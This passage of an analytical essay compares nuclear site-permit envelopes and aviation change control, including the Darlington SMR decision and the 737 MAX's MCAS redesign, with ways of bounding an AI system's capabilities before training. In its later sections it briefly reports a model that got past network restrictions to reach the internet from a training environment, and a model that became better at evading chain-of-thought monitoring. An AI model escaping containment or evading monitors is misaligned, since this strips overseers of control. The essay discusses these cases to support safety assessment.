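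While the permit is in force, the NRC may change these terms only to bring the permit into line with the rules that applied when it was issued, to protect the public adequately, to update the emergency planning, or to grant a change the company requests.

When the company applies to build, the NRC treats the matters it decided earlier as resolved. Opponents cannot reopen those decisions at the hearing just because they disagree with them. They can argue that the reactor does not fit the design parameters, that the company has not met a condition, or that there is significant new information about an environmental effect. They can also raise any significant environmental issue that the earlier proceeding did not resolve.

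If the reactor falls outside the envelope, the company can request a variance in its application to build. The NRC judges the request by the same technical criteria it applied to the site permit, and opponents can contest it, so a company can't get a weaker standard by obtaining its permit first and raising the difficulty afterwards. The company must make the request before the NRC issues the licence to build, because the NRC grants no variances from the site permit after that. British wind farm consents also bind the developer to limits, but Part 52 goes into more detail about who may challenge what, and when.

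Companies want this protection because it lets them resolve problems with a site before they spend heavily on a reactor. They can also wait to see which reactors become available and at what price. But NEI acknowledges that two separate reviews may take longer and cost more in fees than one.

The permit for Clinch River in Tennessee, which also used an envelope, took three years and seven months. According to Hicks, the NRC received the application in May 2016, accepted it for review at the end of that year and issued the permit in December 2019. In 2003 the staff had expected such reviews to take about 33 months. The permit didn't allow anyone to build a complete reactor there or run one. Before doing either, the applicant still needed a review of an actual design.

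### The Darlington reactor

The best-documented comparison between an envelope and a reactor chosen later comes from Canada, where Ontario Power Generation (OPG) wanted to build new reactors beside its existing plant at Darlington. OPG applied for a licence to prepare the site in 2006, before anyone had chosen a design. It adopted the American method and in June 2007 asked six vendors for data on nine reactors (McEachern, 2023, *Use of Plant Parameters Envelope to Encompass the Reactor Designs being considered*).

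OPG's contractor took the limiting value for each parameter and sent the result back to the six vendors to confirm that it covered their designs. Two of them, AECL and Areva, confirmed this. In 2008 the Ontario government invited four vendors to bid. GE-Hitachi declined, and OPG narrowed the envelope to the remaining three designs. In 2010 the panel reviewing the project told OPG to consider alternative technologies, and OPG added a fourth design, the Enhanced CANDU 6.

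The panel held its hearing in 2011 and concluded that the project was unlikely to cause significant environmental harm if OPG kept its commitments and followed the panel's recommendations. It recommended a new environmental assessment if the reactor chosen was "fundamentally different" from those the envelope covered. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) issued the licence to prepare the site in 2012.

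Ontario postponed its plans for large reactors the next year. In December 2021, ten years after the hearing, OPG chose the BWRX-300, a small reactor from GE-Hitachi, the vendor that had declined to bid. It is a boiling-water reactor, and none of the four designs in the final envelope was one. The assessment had covered up to 4,800 megawatts, while four BWRX-300s would produce 1,200.

OPG's site licence required OPG to compare the new reactor, the BWRX-300, with the envelope. According to CNSC's *Darlington New Nuclear Project public summary*, the reactor was within the limits on 130 of the 198 parameters and outside them on 8. The other 60 did not apply, some because they concerned cooling towers, which the reactor does not need. The reactor therefore met about 94 per cent of the limits that applied.

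| What fell outside the envelope | OPG's reasons for accepting it |
|---|---|
| Faster withdrawal of lake water for fire protection, and more water in storage (two parameters) | The plant would take less water from the municipal supply overall |
| Deeper foundations | The effect on groundwater would be temporary, whereas the original assessment predicted a permanent change |
| A lower release point for airborne radioactivity, and a different mix of radioactive substances (two parameters) | Total emissions would be about 1.5 per cent of the earlier estimate, and the public would receive a lower dose |
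| More radioactivity per volume of solid waste, and heavier casks for spent fuel (two parameters) | There would be less waste and less radioactivity in total; OPG would use suitable handling equipment and upgrade the roads |
| A different factor for calculating wind loads | An updated calculation supported the earlier conclusions about the buildings |

In each row, OPG looked beyond the parameter to the harm it was meant to limit. Airborne radioactivity is the clearest example. The BWRX-300 would release slightly more radioiodine and carbon-14 than the assessment had allowed for, but much less of other substances. The calculated dose is better evidence of safety than the low total, because it accounts for how harmful each substance is. For a member of the public, the dose from four reactors was 1.2 microsieverts a year, less than one eight-hundredth of the legal limit.

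CNSC staff accepted this reasoning, and the Commission held a public hearing in January 2024 with submissions from 40 intervenors. In CNSC's *Record of Decision* (2024), dated 19 April, the Commission found that the BWRX-300 was not fundamentally different from the reactors in the assessment and that OPG did not need a new one. It left the question of whether the reactor was safe to build to further hearings, and issued its decision on 4 April 2025. Power Magazine's *Canada Approves First Grid-Scale SMR Construction at Darlington* reports that OPG received a licence to build one BWRX-300. The American Nuclear Society's *Ontario Power Generation issues license to build an SMR at Darlington* explains that the licence contains hold points, and that OPG needs the regulator's approval to go beyond each of them.

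### Did the old assessment still apply?

Bonasia (2024), in *Ontario to build first SMR based on ‘fictitious amalgam’*, reported that environmental and safety experts were alarmed by the decision to reuse a 2011 assessment that had not considered a specific reactor. The use of a fictitious reactor is a weak objection in itself, since no composite worst case describes a specific reactor.

The "fundamentally different" test is more open to criticism. A reactor can miss several limits without being fundamentally different, and the test does not define how many it can miss or by how much, so the Commission had to use its judgement. The calculations for the eight parameters make the decision look reasonable, but the verbal test alone would not have ruled out a worse reactor. The American rule is stricter as written, because the applicant has to justify each variance against the original technical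 criteria.

OPG also changed the envelope after choosing the reactor. McEachern explains that where the BWRX-300 did not fit, either the designers altered it until it did, or OPG revised the envelope if it could show that this would not create an unreasonable risk. The 2023 version covers all five designs, but OPG had added the BWRX-300's figures to that version, so its coverage is not evidence that the original envelope was wide enough. The comparison was informative because OPG and the CNSC used the older version and accounted for the differences, whereas a reactor would always pass a check against limits already revised to fit it.

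The site may change too. By the time of the decision, experts had identified more birds and bats, and a species of turtle, as needing protection. Comparing reactor figures would not have revealed this, so OPG also reviewed the surroundings, from air quality to wildlife. CNSC staff agreed that the changes did not alter the original conclusions. It helped that four small reactors would take up less space than the large ones in the assessment, so that OPG could keep features such as three ponds and some woodland used by endangered bats.

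The strongest reply to the critics is that the old assessment did not authorise the reactor. It was limited to environmental effects, and regulators looked again at both the differences and the site before relying on it. For the same reason, the Darlington figures show only that an envelope can remain useful for a decade while the technology changes, not that regulators could have judged the safety of the BWRX-300 in 2011.

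### An envelope without a site

In 2026 the NRC extended the method to projects that have chosen neither a reactor nor a site. Its *Generic Environmental Impact Statement for Licensing of New Nuclear Reactors* (2026) sets one envelope of limits for the plant, whatever its reactor technology, and another for the site, which could be anywhere in the country that meets the NRC's siting rules. The new regulation took effect on 26 May.

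Engineers had already tried a similar approach for reactors that differ more from one another than the large ones at Darlington. *Advanced Nuclear Reactor Plant Parameter Envelope and Guidance* (McDowell and Goodman, 2021) provides one envelope for reactors with a thermal output of up to 60 megawatts and another for those between 60 and 1,000. The possible designs included reactors cooled by gas, molten salt and liquid metal. One envelope can cover such different reactors because it describes their effects on the surroundings, such as water use, land use and emissions.

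The NRC's statement treats only some questions this way. In the 2024 draft, the NRC staff examined 122 environmental issues and reached general conclusions on 100. For most of these they expected little harm if a project met the relevant limits and assumptions, and for some they expected a benefit. Another 20 needed a separate analysis for each project, and the staff left the remaining two as uncertain.

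An applicant can use the generic review's conclusion on an issue if its project meets the conditions and nobody has found significant new information that would change the conclusion. If the project doesn't meet a limit, the applicant has to separately analyze the issues that depend on that limit, but it can still use the conclusions on the others. This reduces repetition, though the NRC still has to write a supplementary statement for each project.

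This division was useful because the staff did not have to fit every effect into an envelope. A developer of AI systems could likewise set limits in advance for the hazards it understands and mark the rest for separate assessment. But it would have to wait for that assessment before claiming that the whole system was safe.

### Certifying a reactor with parts unfinished

Under Part 52, a vendor can also have the NRC certify a reactor design before anyone has chosen a site, if the design is detailed enough. The vendor assumes site conditions, such as the strength of earthquakes and the weight of snow, and a power company later checks that the conditions at its site are no worse.

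Digital control technology was changing quickly in the 1990s, so a vendor that specified every component would probably have certified equipment that was out of date by the time anyone built the plant. For a few such areas, the NRC accepted design acceptance criteria instead of a finished design. These are limits, methods and procedures that the eventual design must follow. The NRC used them when it certified the ABWR and System 80+ reactors in 1997.

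The certification might fix which signals must shut the reactor down and require separate channels, so that one fault cannot disable them all. The criteria describe how the designers must specify, write and test the software. The company later completes the design and shows the NRC that it followed the criteria. The NRC also used such criteria for piping and radiation protection, where engineers needed information about the components they would buy and install.

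The main objection is that the NRC makes its safety finding before it has seen the design of an important system. This may be tolerable for pipes, because the criteria can include numerical stress limits, and an inspector can check a calculation against them. But for digital controls, much of what the criteria require is a procedure, and a team can follow a good procedure and still write software with a dangerous fault. The public also has less chance to challenge the details, because they appear only after the certification.

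Supporters of design acceptance criteria can reply that insisting on every detail would be worse, because vendors would have to either install obsolete controls or keep asking the NRC for changes to the certified design. The criteria also leave the required functions in place, and the NRC can inspect the work as it proceeds.

The reply is reasonable for a reactor because the rest of the design is nearly complete. Engineers know what the controls have to do, and physical barriers and other systems provide some protection if the controls fail. For an AI system, the unfinished part may be the trained model, on which most of the system's behaviour depends. Rules for training it could be useful, but they would support a much weaker conclusion than similar rules do for one part of a well-understood plant.

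The final step is to check the plant as built. The licence lists inspections, tests and analyses, each with acceptance criteria. If an early site permit includes such a list, federal regulations (eCFR) require the NRC to find that the checks are "necessary and sufficient", within the permit's scope, to provide reasonable assurance that the plant will conform to its licence and the law. A combined licence, which covers both construction and operation, contains a fuller list, including any design acceptance criteria that remain open. The company carries out the checks and cannot operate the plant until the NRC finds that the acceptance criteria are met.

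A test of a cooling pump, for example, would measure the flow from the installed pump and compare it with the figure in the licence. This would reveal a wrong part or a bad installation, but not an error in the engineers' calculation of the required flow, because a pump can deliver the flow specified in the licence and still be too small.

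## How does aviation deal with a design that changes after assessment?

A civil aviation regulator approves one defined design, known as the type design. To change it later, the manufacturer must show that the change and whatever it affects meet the safety rules. An aircraft manufacturer cannot have a range of possible aircraft approved, unlike an American power company, which can have a site approved before it chooses a reactor.

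Aviation therefore depends on someone noticing each change and working out its consequences. This usually works, but it failed badly with the Boeing 737 MAX, when Boeing made a flight-control function much more powerful without updating some of the safety documents that described it.

### Assessing a design while it takes shape

In the United States, a manufacturer applies to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for a type certificate. As FAA (1997) explains, the regulations designate the standards for that kind of product, and the applicant must show that the product complies. The FAA and the manufacturer settle early on which edition of each standard applies, usually the one in force on the application date. This temporarily spares the designers from having to follow every new rule. According to the eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates*, an application to change an airliner's certificate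 lasts five years. If the project takes longer, the applicant must move to a later application date and meet the standards in force on that date.

Engineers look for hazards while they are designing the aircraft. They turn what they find into safety requirements, such as that no single fault may cause a catastrophe. Bloomfield and Rushby stress that engineers must repeat this work, because a new part can bring new hazards. If they add a fire suppression system to the electronics bay, for example, they must consider what happens when that system fails. They repeat the analysis until it stops changing, and then show that the finished aircraft meets the requirements.

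The first hazard analysis therefore covers an unfinished design, as an early AI safety case would. The engineers expect to redo it, so they don't try to make it valid for every aircraft they might build.

### One aircraft, many flying conditions

An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of conditions in which it may fly. Engineers draw part of it as a diagram of speed against load factor, which is the aircraft's lift divided by its weight. The load factor is 1 in level flight. In a tight turn or a sharp pull-up it may be 2, and the wings then carry twice the aircraft's weight.

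Suppose an airliner stalls at 120 knots in level flight, which means that below this speed its wings cannot produce enough lift to hold it up. The most lift a wing can produce grows with the square of the speed, so the highest load factor the aircraft can reach at speed *V* is roughly:

*n* = (*V* / 120)<sup>2</sup>

At 170 knots the result is about 2, and at 190 knots it is about 2.5. American rules require an airliner's structure to withstand a load factor of at least 2.5, and 1.5 times that load without breaking. Below 190 knots, this aircraft would stall before exceeding a load factor of 2.5. Above 190 knots, its wings could produce enough lift to exceed 2.5, so the top of the diagram becomes a flat line at that value. The right-hand edge is the highest speed the structure has to withstand, and the bottom edge covers manoeuvres that push the aircraft downwards.

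The highest loads often occur at the corners of the diagram, but the critical corner differs from part to part. Total lift can be 2.5 times the weight at both 190 knots and top speed, but at 190 knots the wing meets the air at a steep angle, while at top speed the angle is shallow and the air tends to twist the wing more. The weight of fuel in the wings also partly offsets their upward bending, so the worst case for the wing root may be a full cabin with nearly empty wing tanks. The rules require engineers to check enough points along the edges of the diagram and inside it to find the highest load on each part.

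This resembles searching a design envelope for a worst case, except that the design stays the same and only the flying conditions vary. If the manufacturer changes the wing, it has to redraw the diagram.

### When a change has to meet newer standards

The regulations divide changes to an approved design into minor and major ones. A minor change has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability, operation or anything else that bears on whether the aircraft is fit to fly. Every other change is major. How much the manufacturer has to show depends on the size of the change:

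| Change | What the manufacturer must do |
|---|---|
| Minor | Follow an approval method that the FAA accepts, which may allow approval before the FAA receives any data |
| Major, but not significant | Show that the change and the areas it affects comply; the standards may be older ones, though generally no older than those in the existing certificate |
| Significant | Show that the change and the areas it affects comply with current standards, unless an exception applies |
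| So extensive that the FAA must investigate nearly everything again | Apply for a new type certificate |

The middle two rows come from section 21.101 of the regulations, known as the changed product rule. The FAA's *Designation of applicable regulations* (2022) page preserves an earlier version, which generally let the manufacturer choose between the standards in its old certificate and current ones. The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013) says the agency introduced the stricter rule in 2000 because small changes had accumulated into large differences from the original product.

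The FAA must judge a design change together with all relevant earlier ones. A change automatically counts as significant if the aircraft no longer keeps its general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. Even for a significant change, a manufacturer may use older standards for parts that the change does not affect, and for affected parts if the current standard would add little safety or would be impractical. If no existing standard deals properly with a novel feature, the FAA writes special conditions for it.

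The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967, and the MAX was the twelfth model derived from the original. A 2020 report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, found that Boeing had listed 201 significant differences between the MAX and an earlier 737. In July 2012 the FAA classed the MAX as a significant change, so current standards applied unless Boeing could justify an exception.

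One exception was for the alerting system that helps pilots decide which of several warnings to deal with first. New airliners had commonly carried such systems since 1982. Boeing argued that meeting the current standard would be impractical because the cost was out of proportion to the gain in safety, and the FAA agreed. The finished aircraft had to meet a mixture of standards dating from 1967 to 2012.

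### How MCAS outgrew its assessment

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward and higher on the wings. In some conditions they made the nose more likely to pitch up. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail.

Boeing first designed MCAS for high speeds and for manoeuvres that airline pilots would not normally make. It could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly as it approached a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

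Boeing continued to assume that pilots would recognise an unwanted activation within four seconds and have plenty of time to regain control. On that basis it gave MCAS a less critical hazard rating and avoided more complex safety assessments, according to Insurance Journal's (2020) report on a timeline by the Department of Transportation's Inspector General. But Boeing already had evidence that this assumption could fail. In a November 2012 simulator test, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing cited the test repeatedly in internal documents but did not report it to the FAA, because no specific rule required it to.

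Boeing and the investigators disagree about how well the company informed the FAA of the redesign. Boeing told the House committee that it had informed the FAA many times and that FAA staff had observed the expanded version during flight tests. The Inspector General found that people involved in the flight tests did know about it, but Courthouse News reported that the FAA's certification engineers and the staff who approved pilot training said they did not. Both accounts can be true, because the information reached one part of the FAA without reaching the people whose decisions depended on it.

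Boeing's managers approved the redesign of MCAS at a meeting on the morning of 30 March 2016. A little over three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an FAA official for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The official agreed without knowing about the redesign. The House committee could not establish whether the pilot knew about it.

The most direct failure of change control was in the paperwork. The FAA had set up the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from NASA, the FAA and nine other aviation authorities, to review the certification of the 737 MAX's flight controls. In *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the panel asked whether poor communication helped explain why nobody had dealt with the consequences of turning MCAS from a "relatively benign" system into a "much more aggressive" one. It found that Boeing had not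 updated the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to describe the expansion of MCAS to low speeds. Reuters quoted its finding that Boeing never evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function in the documents it submitted.

The panel believed that the FAA's engineers would probably have required a separate paper on this new use of the stabiliser if they had known the details. That paper would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface on the tail that pilots use to raise the nose. The FAA and Boeing produced 88 such papers on the MAX, and none was specifically about MCAS.

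### What better change control would not have fixed

Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air gave false readings, which caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The late redesign made each push much stronger, but the crashes also had several other causes that came before the redesign or had little to do with it.

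MCAS relied on only one of these sensors at a time. A Boeing engineer authorised to act for the FAA had asked in December 2015, three months before the redesign, whether this made the aircraft vulnerable. The simulator test that cast doubt on the pilots' reaction time took place more than three years before the redesign. A new hazard assessment in 2016 would have given Boeing another chance to notice both problems, but even a careful one could have kept the same wrong assumption about pilots.

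Boeing had previously built a safer version of MCAS for a military tanker. It took readings from at least two sensors, could move the stabiliser only once per activation, and let the pilot override it by pulling back on the stick. The engineers therefore did not need to invent a solution. This also suggests that a function's established name is poor evidence that it still has its old safeguards.

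Commercial motives affected how Boeing described MCAS. Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move pilots from the older 737 to the MAX without simulator training. In 2013 its employees agreed to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an existing function because, according to the minutes, calling it new might bring "greater certification and training impact". The international panel also found too few FAA specialists on the project and signs of "undue pressures" on Boeing employees who approved designs on the FAA's behalf, according to Insurance Journal (2019). By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing.

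### What changed afterwards

Boeing redesigned MCAS so that it uses two sensors and no longer activates repeatedly, and recommended simulator training for pilots. The FAA reviewed these changes, along with changes to the cockpit displays and emergency checklists, before the aircraft returned to service (FAA, 2022).

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to give the FAA details of any system that can alter an airliner's flight path without a pilot's command. Manufacturers must also report design changes that would materially alter what they have already submitted. The FAA must set milestones during certification at which it checks whether a system has changed enough to count as novel. These requirements address functions that grow after their first assessment.

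The international panel had wanted a broader reform. It found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed product rule, and that the rule worked for separate changes. But the panel thought it dealt poorly with the combined effect of many changes, interactions between systems, and the people who fly the aircraft. The panel recommended evaluating every change from the perspective of the whole aircraft, including its pilots and maintenance crew. It also wanted criteria for deciding when an old design can no longer support modern safety standards. As of August 2026, section 21.101 still required manufacturers to assess only the change and the areas it affects.

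### Would a new certificate have made the MAX safer?

People disagree about whether treating the MAX as a changed product was to blame. A special committee set up by the Secretary of Transportation asked a range of experts whether a new type certificate would have led to closer scrutiny or a safer aircraft, and they consistently said no. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX told the Senate that this was "utterly incorrect", because a new certificate would have required modern safety features that the amended one did not.

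The engineer has a good argument about the alerting system. Boeing used an exception to the changed product rule to avoid installing it, and some experts believe the system might have reduced the pilots' confusion. The special committee has the better argument about MCAS, because Boeing could also have expanded that function halfway through an entirely new certification, and nobody would have reassessed it unless the right engineers had heard about the change.

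Accounts also differ on how seriously the regulatory system failed. The two senior Republicans on the House committee and its aviation subcommittee said, in a statement published by AJOT, that the FAA had followed its process and that the assumptions behind its decisions needed another look. The Democratic staff thought that two fatal crashes of an aircraft that complied with the rules proved the system "fundamentally flawed". According to HSToday, the Inspector General agreed in a later review that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but found that limits in the FAA's guidance had led to a significant misunderstanding of MCAS.

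Aviation's general record supports the more favourable view. When the international panel reported, fatal airliner crashes had averaged one for every 2.5 to 3 million flights worldwide over five years, and US airlines had lost one passenger in more than ten years. The record is weaker evidence about software that takes on a new role late in development, because most of those flights were on aircraft that engineers understood well. The panel thought that following every rule might no longer be enough for such software.

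### Bounding a design or controlling its changes

A nuclear site permit sets limits, and the reactor is compared with them later. Aviation has only a weak equivalent. A manufacturer can have a major change to an engine approved for several configurations of that engine, but it has to identify each configuration and show that the change is compatible with it.

In aviation's method, the final evidence concerns the aircraft that airlines will fly, so nobody has to assess a composite worst case. But a missed change can leave an old assessment in place for a new design. An envelope could have helped with MCAS, although it would not have revealed that one sensor was too few. If Boeing had treated 0.6 degrees as a binding limit on its hazard assessment, the new figure of 2.5 degrees would have clearly exceeded it, and somebody would have had to justify the change.

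The hardest part of aviation's method for AI developers to copy is deciding which areas a change affects. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) sets a standard of near-complete understanding of how a critical system works, because testing alone cannot establish a failure rate as low as one in a billion. Bloomfield and Rushby consider that understanding infeasible for current machine learning. Even in aviation, where engineers understand their systems much better, components that each work correctly can cause a disaster together, and the paper includes the MCAS crashes among its examples.

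An aircraft manufacturer that fits a new seat can usually explain why the engines are unaffected, and may leave them out of its new assessment. Further training of an AI model may change any part of its behaviour, including behaviour the training was not meant to affect. The developer therefore has nothing equivalent to leave out unless it has evidence that some of the earlier results still hold.

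## Which properties of an AI system can be bounded before it exists?

Before training starts, an AI developer can decide how much computation to use, which data to include, and what tools and permissions the finished system will have. It cannot decide in the same way what the model will be able to do, how it will tend to behave, or how easily people will be able to monitor it, and must test the model to find out. These properties are harder to limit in advance than the developer's decisions, and much of the risk depends on them.

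### What developers choose and what they discover

Some limits on chosen properties bound the harm directly. Suppose a company wants to run 50 copies of an AI agent that buys supplies, and its bank will block any copy from spending more than $10,000 a day. Together the copies can spend at most $500,000 a day, however capable they are. The company can make this argument before it picks a model.

The argument depends on the bank's limit holding. A capable enough agent might open an account elsewhere or persuade an employee to raise the limit. The model that reached the internet from OpenAI's training environment in September got past network restrictions meant to prevent this. So a limit on permissions bounds the harm only if the system lacks the skill to get around it, and the developer has to discover whether it does.

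We can infer even less about an AI system from limits on its training. Reactor engineers, by contrast, can calculate many of the effects they need to bound from a few design figures. For example, a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat and turns 1,000 of them into electricity has to get rid of the other 2,000. If all that heat went into evaporating water, at about 2.4 megajoules per kilogram, the plant would lose roughly 830 kilograms of water a second. The calculation works for any reactor with those two figures because it follows from conservation of energy. Aircraft engineers can likewise calculate the lift on a wing from its shape and speed.

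Engineers in those industries also depend on some properties they can only discover. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted activation of MCAS within four seconds, and no law of physics supported that figure. Most of the important properties of AI systems also have to be discovered. No known law predicts how much computation it takes to produce a model that can break into a bank. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear as the company's models became better at predicting text.

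### Limits at each layer

A developer can still set useful limits at every layer of the configuration. The table gives examples, with the kind of evidence that would support each limit and how it is most likely to mislead.

| Layer | What the developer can limit | Evidence for the bounding value | Main way it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Size of the network; how much reasoning happens outside readable text | Design documents; tests on small models of the same type | A new type of network achieves more at the same size |
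| Pre-training | Computation; sources of data | Computing records; checks on samples of the data; smaller runs | Better methods get more out of the same computation |
| Post-training | Computation; kinds of task and reward; number of rounds | Results of similar training on earlier models | The rewards encourage behaviour nobody intended |
| Deployment stack | Tools, permissions, number of copies, computing budget | Access controls; attempts to break the safeguards | The system gets past a control, or new software draws out more ability |

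A limit on the architecture's size is simple to check but not very informative. A requirement that the architecture produce readable reasoning may be more useful, because many monitoring systems look for trouble in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. This requirement ensures that there is text to monitor, but the text may not reveal what the model is doing. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that in some tests this model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading such monitoring.

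A cap on pre-training computation can become too loose without anyone changing it. Suppose that better methods halve the computation needed for a given result each year. After two years, a model trained at the cap would be as good as one that needed four times that computation when the developer set the cap. An employee of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, said in a personal capacity that a large part of AI's acceleration seems to come from using computation more efficiently (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Developers should therefore specify the training methods on which they base a cap, or set it to expire after a fixed time.

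The developer can also influence a model's tendencies by choosing its training data and rewards. OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra's better alignment to improvements ranging from the composition of its pre-training data to the grading of its answers during reinforcement learning. This is evidence that these choices matter, but it does not give a bounding value, because nobody can yet use a description of a model's training data to calculate how often the model will deceive its users.

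The deployment stack is the easiest layer to limit, since the developer can often enforce the limits in ordinary software. The stack is also easy to describe too loosely, and seemingly minor technical settings can greatly change what a model achieves.

### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games that an AI system has to work out without instructions. The score depends on how efficiently the system plays compared with people. Engineers connect the model to the games through software called a harness, which controls, among other things, what information the model keeps from one move to the next.

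In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the ARC-AGI-3 test with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize, which runs the test, uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies. Under that harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations.

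A developer who used the Standard harness to estimate the most GPT-6 Astra could do would have greatly underestimated what it could do for a customer using the other harness. A limit on the computing budget would not have excluded the better result, because the run that scored 99.9 per cent cost about $19,000, while the one that scored 62.7 per cent cost about $26,000. A design envelope therefore needs to specify how the system handles memory as well as how much computing it may use.

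The test also varied how much reasoning the model did before each move. With the Standard harness, the model scored 35.2 per cent with no extra reasoning and 17.5 per cent at the "low" setting. With the Provider Adapter, "high" slightly outperformed "max". The most capable configuration therefore isn't always at one end of the range, so the worst case can again lie in the middle.

The same model can look mediocre or nearly perfect at puzzle games depending on its memory settings. Skill at these games is not dangerous in itself, and a change of harness might make less difference to a test of hacking or laboratory work, but a developer that wants to rely on such a test would have to check how much difference it makes.

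### Predicting from smaller training runs

If the model does not exist yet, a developer can train smaller versions and extrapolate from them. The error that a model makes in predicting text often falls along a smooth curve as computation increases. A common way to describe the curve is:

*L*(*C*) = *L*<sub>0</sub> + *a* × *C*<sup>−*b*</sup>

Here *L* is the error, *C* is the amount of computation, and *L*<sub>0</sub> is the part of the error that no amount of computation can remove. The developer estimates *L*<sub>0</sub>, *a* and *b* from the smaller runs.

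In the imaginary example below, the developer has finished three runs and wants to predict a fourth. The dangerous task has 20 independent steps, all of which must succeed.

| Computation | Prediction error | Success on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.30 | 70% | 0.08% |
| 10 | 1.10 | 80% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 0.98 | 90% | 12% |
| 1,000 (not yet run) | 0.91 | 95% | 36% |

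The error falls by 0.20 and then by 0.12, so each improvement is 60 per cent of the previous one. The next should be about 0.07, which gives an error of 0.91. The error is fairly straightforward to forecast, but the success rate on the whole task is much harder to predict, because it rises from almost nothing to more than a third while the error changes only gradually. If the developer had tried the whole task 100 times with each of the two smallest models, it would probably have seen one or two successes in total, and could easily have decided that the task was out of reach.

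Measuring the individual steps would have given more warning. But the developer would need to know the steps, and a better model might find a shorter route that nobody had tested. It might also recover from a failed step, so multiplying the steps' success rates would underestimate its overall success rate.

A forecast used in a safety case should come with a range, and the developer should use the less favourable end. The developer can test its forecasting method by setting aside the result of its largest run, predicting it from the smaller ones, and checking whether the real result falls within the range. Few developers have enough large runs to learn much from this test, since even a method that fails one time in four has about a 6 per cent chance of getting ten predictions right in a row.

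### Leaving room for improvement

The developer also has to allow for later improvements to the same model, as Buhl and colleagues do with their one-year buffer. It is difficult to decide how large such a buffer should be.

The ARC-AGI-3 results allow a rough test. Two months before GPT-6 Astra's result, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described an experiment on an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model scored 13.3 per cent on the public games with ARC Prize's harness, and 38.3 per cent when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and condensed the conversation instead of cutting off the oldest part.

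If a cautious assessor had used this gain of 25 percentage points as the margin for the next model, GPT-6 Astra, adding it to that model's 62.7 per cent would have given an upper estimate of 87.7 per cent, well below the actual 99.9. The error would have been larger at the lowest reasoning settings. With "low" reasoning, the Provider Adapter added about 80 points. The comparison is imperfect because the older model played the public games and the newer one played mostly private games, but the newer model gained more than 25 points at every reasoning setting.

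A margin based on an older model may therefore be too small for a newer one, perhaps because the newer one makes better use of the same help. Percentages are also an awkward unit for margins, because once a model scores close to 100, the test can't show how much further it might improve. It would be better to define the margin by task difficulty. For example, the developer might require that the model fail at tasks clearly easier than the one that would cause harm.

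### Testing harder than users will

Another way to find an upper bound is to give testers advantages that ordinary users lack. If experts with better tools, more time and more computing power cannot get the model to do something dangerous, ordinary users are unlikely to manage it. This testing, called capability elicitation, may include training the model further on the dangerous task or removing its tendency to refuse.

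ARC Prize also tried GPT-6 Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it run its own code. The model wrote a new set of tools for each game, including search programs and small software libraries. For a maze with guards, it began with a pathfinding program, then added others for combat and for predicting the guards' patrols. Testers who didn't let the model run code would not have seen it build these tools.

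A test meant to find the upper limit of a model's performance needs to match the help users already have before it can exceed it. According to OpenAI, the two settings that raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score were already in use in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product. The official test had therefore given the model less help than ordinary customers were getting. That choice was defensible for comparing companies, but it would be a serious mistake when looking for an upper limit.

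Even a well-equipped team has less time to test a model than the public does. If 20 experts each spend 50 hours on it, they spend 1,000 hours in total, while a million users who each spend an hour spend a million. The experts' skill has to make up for that difference, and the developer needs some reason to think it does, such as a record of how often outsiders have later found something its testers missed.

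While the design is still open, the testers should use the most generous deployment stack in the envelope. They can start on an earlier model or a partly trained version of the new one, but they then have to extrapolate from the result as they would from a smaller run.

### Comparing with a model already assessed

A developer might also argue that the new system will have no more capability or access than one it has already assessed. This argument is most convincing when the new model is a smaller version of the old one, trained on the same data with the same methods. American medical device regulators have a legal test for comparing new products with earlier ones, but AI developers have no agreed equivalent.

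A comparison between two models is fair only if both are tested under the same conditions. When GPT-6 Astra came out, many reports compared its score of 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that those scores came from different harnesses. The comparable figure for GPT-6 Astra was 62.7 per cent. That is the figure to use for measuring the improvement between the models, while 99.9 is the one for estimating the most that GPT-6 Astra can do. An assessor needs both kinds of result and must not substitute one for the other.

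When a model is meant to improve on its predecessor, the comparison gives a starting point but no upper limit. The jump from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent was between two models from the same company, and an assessor could not have used the older model's score to predict its size.

### Can a failed test show that a model is incapable?

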